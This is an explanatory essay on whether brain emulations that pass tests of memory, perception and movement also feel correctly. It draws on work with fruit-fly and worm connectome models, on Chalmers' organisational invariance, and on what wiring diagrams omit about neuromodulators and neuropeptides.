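# Does a brain emulation that thinks and perceives correctly also feel correctly?

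## What is being asked about a brain emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to match a brain's outputs by reproducing, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causal dynamics behind them. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) described the basic plan, which is to scan the structure of one particular brain in detail and use the scan to build software that behaves in essentially the same way. Nobody is close to doing this for a human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals (a roundworm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish).

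A good emulation would have to remember, perceive and move as its original did, and researchers know roughly how to test for those abilities. Pain, pleasure, fear and mood are harder to test. They may depend on brain regions and chemical signals that play little part in a maze or memory test. An emulation might then pass every test its builders set and still have the wrong mechanisms for feeling. Or perhaps no emulation could pass those tests without the right mechanisms, in which case passing would also be evidence that it feels correctly.

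### The biology in brief

A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a pulse in one cell usually releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the other cell more or less likely to fire a pulse. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses, and how strongly. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image them under an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice.

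Besides brief messages from one cell to its neighbour, much of the brain's signalling involves neuromodulators, neuropeptides and hormones. A neuromodulator, such as dopamine or serotonin, changes how neurons respond, so the same input has a different effect while the chemical is present. A neuropeptide is a small protein-like molecule that often acts at a distance from the cell that released it. Examples include oxytocin and the opioid peptides, the brain's own counterparts of morphine. A hormone travels in the blood between the body and the brain. Under stress, for instance, the adrenal glands release cortisol, which then reaches the brain.

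The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps breathing and heartbeat going and helps switch the rest of the brain between sleep and waking. It also contains small clusters of cells that supply much of the brain with serotonin, noradrenaline and, from its upper end, dopamine.

Affect means felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pain, pleasure, fear and mood. Affective circuits are the neurons and chemical signals, anywhere in the brain, that produce or regulate those states. Neuroscientists dispute how much the brainstem contributes to them, but this definition does not depend on the answer.

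### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulations from emulations. A simulation matches its target's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may imitate the diarist's style very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

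Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Let a brain have a state x(t) at time t. It takes in inputs I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X, update rule F and output rule G simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f once the states of the two systems are matched one to one. This condition is much stricter, and comparing outputs does not check it directly.

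Much also depends on the level of detail at which the brain is emulated. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants thought that an emulation would need something between the fourth level and the sixth. The fourth level is a network of spiking neurons with their firing properties and synaptic states. The range matters for affect because modulation states appear in the list only at the fifth level, and concentrations of transmitter chemicals only at the sixth. Two teams could therefore both claim in good faith to have emulated a brain, even if one of them had mostly left out the chemistry.

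A model can count as an emulation without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative measure of how well a model's predictions match the biology. They also rate neuromodulation separately from connectivity, cell types and other features, on a scale that runs from no modulators, through a single one such as dopamine, to several interacting systems with feedback. A model can therefore score highest on connectivity and lowest on neuromodulation, which most current models leave out.

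### How much a passed test should count

Task fidelity is how closely an emulation matches its original on tests of memory, perception, reasoning and movement. Affective fidelity is how closely its affective circuits work like the original's. Transfer is the degree to which task fidelity is evidence of affective fidelity. The question is how much more likely an emulation's affective circuits are to match the original's, given that the emulation matches the original on tasks.

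Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to locate the disagreement. Write T for "the emulation passes the tasks" and A for "its affective circuits match". Then:

odds of A after a pass = odds of A before × P(T given A) / P(T given not A)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially puts the chance of a match at one in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9. If emulations with faulty affective circuits would pass a third as often as emulations with sound ones, a pass triples the odds to 3 to 9 and raises the chance to one in four. If the faulty ones would pass just as often, the chance stays at one in ten. If they would almost never pass, a pass makes a match almost certain. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how easily an emulation could get affect wrong and still pass.

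Full transfer is the view that an emulation that thinks and perceives correctly would almost never feel incorrectly. Its defenders must show that memory, perception and movement depend on the affective circuits so heavily, and in so many ways, that any serious fault in those circuits would lower the emulation's scores on tests of these abilities. Dissociations, which are findings that one function changes while another, measured in the same subjects, does not, would count against this view. An example would be a patient whose pain changes while memory and perception stay the same.

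No transfer is the view that faulty emulations would pass just as often as sound ones. This is a stronger claim than it sounds. It requires that the tasks run without any help from the affective circuits. Even then, the same scan, tracing software and neuron models presumably went into every part of the emulation, so good results on tasks are some reason to think that the method works in general. A defender of no transfer has to explain why that evidence doesn't extend to affect, perhaps because the method captures wiring well and chemistry hardly at all.

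Partial transfer covers everything in between. It is plausible, but not very useful without details about which tasks are evidence about which feelings, and how strong that evidence is. For example, if an emulated rat works harder for food after a simulated fast, that may be decent evidence about its hunger but almost none about chronic pain.

How the builders got their emulation to pass also matters. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings of neural activity often fail to single out one set of model parameters. If a team keeps adjusting free parameters until the model passes, a model with faulty affective circuits can pass more easily, and the ratio in the formula moves closer to one.

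### Whether an emulation feels anything

Even if the circuits match, philosophers disagree about whether a circuit in a computer comes with any feeling. The question about transfer is therefore whether, if an emulation can feel at all, its success on tasks suggests that it feels what the original would have felt. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 list of success criteria has a separate entry for a "mind emulation", which produces subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain's. They wrote that it was not obvious how this criterion relates to the others, and they left it unexamined.

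Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, sorts the main theories of consciousness by what they imply for emulation. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when another mental state is about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so a computer could be conscious. The biological theory, which Mandelbaum draws from the philosopher Ned Block, holds that consciousness requires the specific hardware of neurons, including their exchange of information between electrical and chemical formats. On that view, an emulation running on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, however well it performed.

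Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a live option, not that it is true. Mandelbaum also thinks that defining mental states by their role works better for some states than for others. A state that perception never caused, and that never affected inference or action, could hardly be a belief. It is much less clear that the experience of green, or a motivation, is only a role of this kind. Someone could therefore accept that an emulation has beliefs and still doubt that it feels pain.

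The best-known argument on the other side is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995), which defends a principle of organisational invariance. According to this principle, if a system is conscious, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences, whatever it is made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on one another and on inputs, and how they produce outputs.

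Chalmers defends the principle by supposing it false, so that a silicon duplicate of his brain has no experience. He then imagines replacing the neurons in the original brain with chips, one at a time. Each chip receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces, so the brain's organisation and behaviour never change. Yet experience is rich at the start and gone by the end. It could vanish when a single neuron is replaced, but that would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any other known. Otherwise it fades, and someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers names Joe, complains of a throbbing headache and judges that he has one while feeling only the mildest twinge. Joe is conscious and reasons perfectly well, but he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience does not fade at all.

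A companion argument addresses the possibility that the duplicate feels something different rather than nothing. In this thought experiment, a silicon copy of one brain circuit sits next to the original, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch would change the subject's experience of an apple from red to blue and back, but the subject would notice nothing, because every judgment would stay the same. The same reasoning applies to feelings such as pain. If flipping the switch turned a person's pain on and off, the person would keep wincing and complaining throughout.

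Chalmers offers these as arguments from plausibility, not as proof. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a patient who panics inwardly at going blind while hearing their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that if the organisation has not changed, nothing in the system could constitute that panic. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to block the argument partly by appealing to vagueness in consciousness. Mogensen also notes that the principle is only a conditional, so it could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only living tissue to have the required organisation.

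### From a test score to an organisation

Even if Chalmers is right, passed tests alone don't establish shared experience. His principle applies to systems with the same organisation, whereas tests only sample outputs, which a system with quite different inner rules might also produce. Chalmers also requires the organisation to match in enough detail to fix all of a system's behavioural dispositions. For an animal, those include flinching, screaming, guarding a wound and losing interest in food, most of which a battery of mazes and object-recognition trials doesn't test.

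Chalmers also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states. A sleeping twin may have the same organisation as a waking one but does not share the waking twin's experiences. Similarly, an emulation with perfect wiring but the wrong starting level of a stress hormone could have different experiences from its original.

Whether the principle applies also depends on what counts as a component. Chalmers says that if glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, play a non-trivial role, they belong to the organisation and need replacing too. By the same reasoning, neuromodulators and hormones belong to it wherever they affect how the brain works. An emulation without them would not have the original's organisation, so the principle would not apply to it. The argument therefore strongly supports the claim that a complete copy would feel what the original feels, but by itself it does not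 support the same claim about a copy that merely does well on tests.

### What depends on the answer

The question matters partly for scientific reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians hope to test psychiatric treatments on emulations. An emulation with the wrong mood chemistry could pass every memory test and still give them badly misleading results.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat virtual animals. The principle, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that people should presume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes an example from the same paper: if it is cruel to pinch the tail of a living mouse, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail of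 an emulated one.

The word "could" makes this a sensible precaution for people who do not know whether emulated mice suffer. But it takes the original animal as the guide to what is good or bad for the copy, which is reliable only to the extent that their affective circuits match. Laboratory staff know that mice like a nest and dislike a bright open space, and they could furnish a virtual cage accordingly. If the emulation's circuits for fear or pain work differently, that cage might be harmless or dreadful. The staff could not work out which from good maze scores, and the mouse could not tell them. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) makes the related point that emulated animals would find it difficult or impossible to communicate their own choices.

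People already argue that a copied brain would feel. After news that researchers had simulated an entire fly brain on a laptop, Braathen wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the simulation should in theory feel pleasure and pain, since the researchers had fully copied the brain. Braathen also asked whether making millions of such flies, in ideal conditions, would increase overall welfare, and leaned towards yes, with some uncertainty about how the simulated brain receives its stimuli. The company Eon Systems has since connected a model of the fly brain to a virtual body, and *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the result as "very much a work-in-progress".

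## What have tests of brain emulations measured so far?

Researchers have tested brain models on the firing of neurons and on simple behaviour, mostly in worms and flies. Among the best-known tests, the closest to a test of affect checks whether a model fly sticks out its mouthparts for sugar and holds them back for something bitter. Proposals for testing a human emulation are much broader, but they also include almost no tests of affect.

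### A test battery for people

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes how someone might test an emulated person. The emulation should match the original rather than score well, so if the original has dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

In some of their tests, researchers would compare the model's spikes with recordings from brains, checking how often cells fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, which cells fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Researchers could apply these measures to affective circuits as well as to any others, if they had recordings from those circuits. But Linssen and Koene note that nobody can yet generally tell what a pattern of spikes means. It would be hard to infer what the emulation felt even from a clear mismatch.

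The behavioural tests mostly come from neuropsychology. Mazes and mental rotation of solid objects test navigation and spatial vision, while peg boards, typing and playing an instrument test movement. In one memory test, people pick out a figure they saw some time ago. In another, they judge whether the current letter matches the one a set number of steps back. Language tests include vocabulary, grammar, fluency and retelling a story. There are several tests of planning and attention, such as the Stroop test, in which a person sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the ink colour. A few tasks need several skills at once, such as redrawing a complicated figure from memory. Linssen and Koene would also check specific personal memories and the person's professional skills.

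None of these tests measures pain, pleasure or mood. The closest are tests of social understanding and helpful behaviour, a questionnaire on how well people regulate their behaviour, and two questionnaires on mystical and spiritual experiences, which testers might induce with simulated drugs or meditation. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about a mystical experience reports feelings, but only from one extraordinary episode. The battery would not show whether a burnt hand hurts as much as it used to, whether food still gives pleasure, or whether the emulation wakes up every morning in despair.

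This omission is odd, because Linssen and Koene do worry about suffering. They imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom. They also warn that cheap emulations could be prone to mental disorders, perhaps including some not found in nature. Clinics use questionnaires on pain and low mood every day, and nothing in the proposal rules out adding them. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient.

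But adding a mood questionnaire would not be enough, because it could not show why an emulation reported feeling bad. Linssen and Koene expect people's needs, desires and personality to change once they leave their biological bodies, so they suggest testing immediately after the upload. If an emulation reports feeling wretched in its first week, its mood chemistry could be faulty, or it could be an excellent copy of someone who has just lost their body.

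### Which models count as emulations

Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum that a model has to meet before it counts as an emulation at all. The website of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

1. It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
2. It follows an accurate connectome at the level of synapses.
3. It includes a diversity of cell types.
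4. It represents each neuron at least as a point, with one voltage and no branches.
5. It runs at the timescale on which neurons fire.

The list does not include neuromodulation. It also omits plasticity, the ability of connections to change with experience, so a minimal emulation would not need to be able to learn.

Schons, who led the work on that report, uses a stricter definition in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. There, a "biologically faithful" emulation needs a verified wiring diagram, connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments, non-neural as well as neural cells, millisecond timing and a virtual body. It also needs interacting neuromodulatory systems with feedback. Schons thinks no existing model should count as fully accurate, and admits that the guide has to leave out hormones and glial cells.

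### A fly brain with one free parameter

Much of the current work on flies starts from a model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues presented in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). The model simulates all 127,400 neurons that had passed proofreading at the time in FlyWire, a connectome of a female fruit fly's (*Drosophila*) brain. It combines the wiring with software predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases.

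Each neuron follows a "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. It adds up its inputs, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

g_i → g_i + w_ji  whenever neuron j fires

Here v_i is the voltage of neuron i, and g_i is the input pushing it up or down. V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The voltage then drops back to −52 millivolts, and input has no effect for 2.2 milliseconds.

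The connectome supplies the weights:

w_ji = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 if j excites, −1 if j inhibits) × W_syn

The model has only one free parameter, W_syn, which is the strength of a single synapse. Shiu and colleagues set it at 0.275 millivolts so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at roughly 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's extendable mouthpart, or proboscis. Every other value came from the connectome, the transmitter predictions, or earlier measurements and models.

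Under the model's equations, one incoming spike at a single synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts, which is about 16 per cent of the jump in g. The voltage peaks about nine milliseconds after the spike. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which takes about 160 excitatory synapses active at the same moment, or fewer if spikes keep arriving.

Every signal in this model briefly excites or inhibits the neuron that receives it. About 7 per cent of the fly's neurons release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (roughly the insect counterpart of noradrenaline), and Shiu and colleagues treated them all as ordinary excitatory cells. A dopamine neuron's only effect in the model is to make the neurons it connects to more likely to fire for a few milliseconds. The model has no neuropeptides, hunger or other internal states. Neurons also stay silent until something excites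 them, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect.

This model arguably falls short even of the minimal definition, since its only cell types are excitatory and inhibitory. It still works surprisingly well. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's own wiring.

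The model also did well on a second behaviour, grooming the antennae, which was not used to set W_syn. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming. The model predicted that one group would activate this cell strongly and that the other would not, despite its 78 synapses onto the cell. Recordings from living flies matched both predictions.

### Scoring the predictions

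Shiu and colleagues ran a broader test on 106 cell types from the brain's main feeding region that they could also find in the connectome. They used flies genetically altered so that red light switches on one chosen cell type. For each type, they shone the light on ten flies and noted whether the rostrum extended. Then they activated the same cells in the model at 50 spikes a second and noted whether MN9 fired.

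| | Rostrum extended in real flies | Rostrum did not extend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. But 92 of the types don't make a fly extend its rostrum, so answering "no" for every type would have been correct for 87 per cent of them. The model missed 4 of the 14 types that do, or 29 per cent.

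The model did much better than chance. Ten of the 11 cell types it predicted to be triggers were real triggers, while 11 cell types picked at random would include only one or two on average. The wiring clearly carries a lot of information about feeding, but an overall accuracy score shows this poorly when one answer is so much more common than the other.

The study's best-known figure has the same problem. Of 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without the screen of cell types, the figure is 84 per cent.

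The study comes closest to affect in its work on taste. In the model, as in real flies, strong activity in the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to sugar. The model also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would keep the fly from extending its proboscis, although earlier work had suggested that they played a role in attraction to low levels of salt. Shiu and colleagues confirmed the prediction in living flies.

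A person who accepts sweet things and refuses bitter ones usually feels pleasure and disgust, but the team measured only whether a motor neuron fired in the model fly. The model has nothing resembling a lasting dislike, since a bitter taste would not make it warier the next time. The result also depends on the assumption that glutamate always inhibits neurons, although in flies it can also excite them. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding.

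### The neuron that needed a neuropeptide

One trigger the model missed was a cell type called Usnea. In living flies, switching Usnea on makes the proboscis extend, and silencing it interferes with feeding. In the model, Usnea was neither necessary nor sufficient for proboscis extension.

Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works partly by releasing a neuropeptide, which would not show up in a count of synapses. To check, they turned down *Amontillado*, a gene flies need to process neuropeptides into their working form, in the Usnea cells alone. The flies behaved as if the team had silenced Usnea. This is good evidence that Usnea's effect on feeding depends on a neuropeptide, although the team says only that Usnea "may require" neuropeptide processing. The experiment did not identify which neuropeptide is involved.

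A supporter of full transfer could find some encouragement here. The model left out a kind of chemical signalling, which probably caused a wrong prediction about behaviour, and an experiment caught the error. The model fly passes a simple test of whether it responds to sugar, but Usnea contributes nothing that matters to that response, whereas a real fly needs it. The model therefore produces the right response partly for the wrong reason, and this came out only because researchers had switched that one cell type on and off in living animals. Mazes and memory tests resemble the sugar test, because they involve no such intervention.

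Shiu and colleagues conclude that their model will poorly represent circuits with extensive neuromodulation. Feeding is an example. The team had earlier found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. Real flies extend the proboscis for sugar when they are hungry. The model has no hunger, so it can represent a fly in only one fixed state. Each run also lasted one simulated second, too short for a fly to get hungry or recover from a fright.

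### Eon's embodied fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues had reported that figure for their 164 predictions, a large share of which concerned the effects of activating one type of cell. They obtained it before the model had a body, so it does not measure how closely Eon's virtual fly behaves like a real one.

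Two days later Eon Systems published a much more careful account. The team had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. The two models run in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom". The body follows these instructions for the next 15 milliseconds.

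Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. They were already trained to imitate real flies. The Eon team chose many of the links between neurons and movements by hand. A second brain model, of the visual system, also runs in the demonstration, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. The virtual fly does not yet flee from threats. Activating the neurons that detect a looming object activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the team has not connected these to the body.

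Eon lists internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as largely missing from its fly model. It also points out that hunger, arousal, mating and neuromodulators all change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. If flies have affect, a model of their affective circuits would need to include these factors, among others. Eon adds that nobody should yet take the work as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

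Critics accepted most of these technical details but objected to the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon. He said his most important advice to the company was not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, explains why the video was weak evidence. It argues that a body that can already walk and groom will hide mistakes in the brain model, so even a random signal could produce what looks like fly behaviour. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, in the newsletter Preserving Hope, also argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar,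 and otherwise walk forward.

This is a strong objection. If a three-line script would pass about as often as a faithful brain model, passing is almost no evidence that a model is faithful. It is even weaker evidence about neuromodulators, which the script lacks. The video adds little to the earlier experiments on Shiu's model, which still provide some evidence because they tested the brain model without a body that makes passing easier.

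Andregg replied, in an interview with The Verge quoted by Preserving Hope, that uploading is not "a binary concept" and comes in levels. That seems reasonable, but as the newsletter points out, it would mean that Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as is any other model that uses real wiring. Anyone who describes uploading in levels also needs to say what each level includes. An emulated fly with accurate taste circuits and no working dopamine system might rank fairly high on one scale and at zero on another.

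The Carboncopies Foundation wants tests to compare a model's internal activity with the animal's, both during tasks and at other times. It says that people who hope to upload themselves care about emotional valence (how good or bad something feels) as well as thoughts and memories, but it doesn't say how to measure valence in a fly.

### A connectome with a nerve cord

One complaint about Eon's fly was that it had no nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, according to Preserving Hope. In September 2026 an international team published a connectome that includes these neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, with the brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck.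 Tracing the connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human work.

The new map can also be compared with the earlier map of a female brain. The two sexes largely share their sensory and motor neurons. They differ mostly in higher regions involved in decisions and the control of behaviour, where the same sensory information is routed into different responses. A model could therefore be right about what a male fly sees and how it moves its legs, but wrong about what it does when it meets another fly. In this case the difference is in the wiring, so a good enough connectome would capture it.

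Within days, people were posting videos of the male connectome apparently playing computer games such as *Beat Saber*, *Doom* and *Minecraft*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find, and most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said that the system was overtrained on a single track, did not work on others and made little use of what the fly saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself until it produced the right moves, and Mineault writes that the connectome is beside the point in those cases.

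When the player takes damage in the *Doom* demonstration, the program sends a reinforcement signal to two dopamine neurons of a type called PPL101, according to its developer, Alex Wormuth, who is quoted in the Hungarian technology article *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?* (PCWPlus). The programmer decided that damage should activate those cells, so their activity is no evidence that the model feels pain or has the fly's own machinery for responding to harm. The dopamine's effect on other cells matters more. If it only briefly excites neighbouring cells, as in Shiu's model, then the demonstration leaves out most of dopamine's normal function.

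Some people who saw the demonstrations worried that someone was torturing a virtual fly. Mineault replied flatly that these virtual brains are not conscious. The demonstrations don't settle whether they are, but they give very little reason to think a virtual fly suffers when it loses a game.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A striking result about behavioural tests comes from a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's nervous system to a fly's body. Worms have no legs, and Brunton and colleagues count more motor neurons for a fly's legs than neurons in a worm's entire body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the first version appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement.

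The team began with the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and left those strengths fixed. The virtual fly had 148 sensors, which measured the angles and movements of its body and legs. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, ignoring what each neuron normally detects, such as touch or chemicals. An artificial neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

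The team trained only this last network. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a target, in this case the recorded leg movements of real flies. After training, the combined creature walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. The worm neurons fired in regular cycles because the stepping legs sent them cyclic signals.

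Brunton and colleagues call their own model scientifically meaningless. They conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's nervous system, because all the learning took place in the network that controlled the legs.

The study did not test a random network, which is one of the reviewers' main complaints. The journal eLife published it with three reviews in August 2026. The editors judged the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis and a better description of the methods. One reviewer asks for comparisons with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome and some simple rhythmic system. Without them, nobody can tell how much the worm's wiring contributed. The same reviewer notes that imitating a short stretch of walking may not be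 a very complex task.

The other two reviews question whether the model is as meaningless as its makers say. Worms crawl and flies walk with rhythmic movements, so the trained network may rely on a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. If so, the same method might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. One reviewer also asks how the team would have known that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way on purpose. This problem is especially serious for affect, because nobody would know in advance that an emulation's pain circuits were wrong, whereas a worm's brain in a fly is an obvious mismatch.

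These objections limit how far the result generalises, but a model with the wrong brain still walked correctly, which is enough to show that realistic walking does not guarantee the right brain. This single case doesn't show how often the same thing would happen with a wider range of tasks. An emulated person who had to pass every test in Linssen and Koene's battery would be much harder to fake with a small trained network at the output.

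The lesson applies most directly to models with a trained part between the brain and the body, including several of the game-playing flies. It applies less directly to Eon's fly, because the team chose its connections by hand. But the controllers that move the fly's legs had already been trained to walk, so the fly could still walk well even if its brain model was wrong.

Shiu's original model, by contrast, has no trained interface. The team read off the activity of motor neurons and other cells that they had identified in the connectome. The model has one free parameter, which left very little room to fit it to dozens of separate experiments. Raising or lowering that parameter by 30 per cent still left the accuracy at 85 per cent or more. The team had also run the kind of shuffling test that the sphinx's reviewers asked for, and the model failed without the real wiring. Its successes are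 therefore evidence about the fly's feeding and grooming circuits.

Shiu's model does well in its tests even though it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation and leaves out neuropeptides entirely, so its results are not evidence about any of these chemicals. The digital sphinx passed because a trained network could make up for the wrong brain. Shiu's model had nothing to make up for its missing chemistry, so most of what the team tested must have needed very little of it, at least over a single second. Stricter limits on training would stop a network from making up for the wrong brain, but they would not make the tests detect missing chemistry. Researchers would need tasks that an animal cannot do properly when its neuromodulators are wrong.

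## What does a wiring diagram leave out?

Shiu's fly model has no neuropeptides partly because the connectome it was built from doesn't record them. Nearly all connectomes come from electron microscopy, which shows the shapes of cells much better than their chemistry. If affective circuits rely on that chemistry more than circuits for sight or movement do, an emulation built from wiring alone will tend to get affect wrong first.

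### Shapes without chemistry

Electron microscope images show a neuron's branches and synapses, as well as its vesicles, the tiny sacs in which it stores its chemical signals. Neuropeptides travel in a dark-centred kind called dense-core vesicles, so an image can suggest that a neuron releases a neuropeptide. It doesn't show which neuropeptide, or which cells have receptors, the proteins that detect it.

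Zanichelli and colleagues add that the images also carry little information about which transmitter a neuron uses, what types of receptor sit at a synapse, or where a cell's ion channels are. Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane, help determine how easily a neuron fires, so two neurons with the same shape and connections could respond quite differently to the same input.

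Wiring and gene expression may not be enough to tell whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from this roundworm. A neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

Some of the wiring itself is also missing. At an electrical synapse, small channels join two neurons directly, so current passes from one to the other without a chemical transmitter. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which describes the FlyWire map, notes that sharper images might reveal these junctions. But nobody knows how small a working junction can be, so every current imaging method of this kind may miss some.

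*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of a fly connectome run without fitting any parameters. The simulation reproduced some known biology, and the researchers attributed its failures to a missing electrical synapse and missing ongoing activity, the firing that goes on in a living brain before any stimulus arrives. More careful tracing of the wiring can't supply the ongoing activity, since a dead brain has none.

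Sandberg and Bostrom expect scanning to lose some of the brain's chemical state, including calcium concentrations, the depletion of vesicles and any neuromodulators diffusing between cells at the time. They think an emulation is very unlikely to need this information. People have remained themselves after comas, and after near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity. At worst, the emulation would forget the period just before the scan.

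This argument is good for memory and identity but weaker for mood. The revived swimmer has glands and brainstem cells that return each chemical to its usual level, whereas an emulation starts with whatever levels its builders choose. If it regulates those levels as the original brain did, it should correct a bad starting value, though it might feel unpleasant for a few hours first. If the regulation is also wrong, the level may never recover.

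### The worm's unwired networks

*C. elegans* is the best animal for studying how much a wiring diagram leaves out. Researchers have had a map of the synapses between its 302 neurons since 1986. They also know a lot about which genes each neuron uses, so they can work out which cells could signal to each other without a synapse.

*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps the possible routes of signalling by monoamines, a family of neuromodulators that includes dopamine and serotonin. The worm uses four of them. For each one, the map connects every neuron that makes it to every neuron that has a receptor for it. The map sets no limit on distance, because experiments had shown that dopamine and serotonin released in a worm's head can affect cells in its tail.

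Only 18 neurons release monoamines, but they have 1,940 possible monoamine connections to 235 neurons. Just 80 of those connections coincide with a chemical or electrical synapse. Two neurons release tyramine, one of the four monoamines, and they form synapses onto 20 others. Of the 114 neurons that have tyramine receptors, only 7 receive a synapse from a tyramine neuron, so someone who had only the wiring diagram would look for tyramine's effects mostly in the wrong cells.

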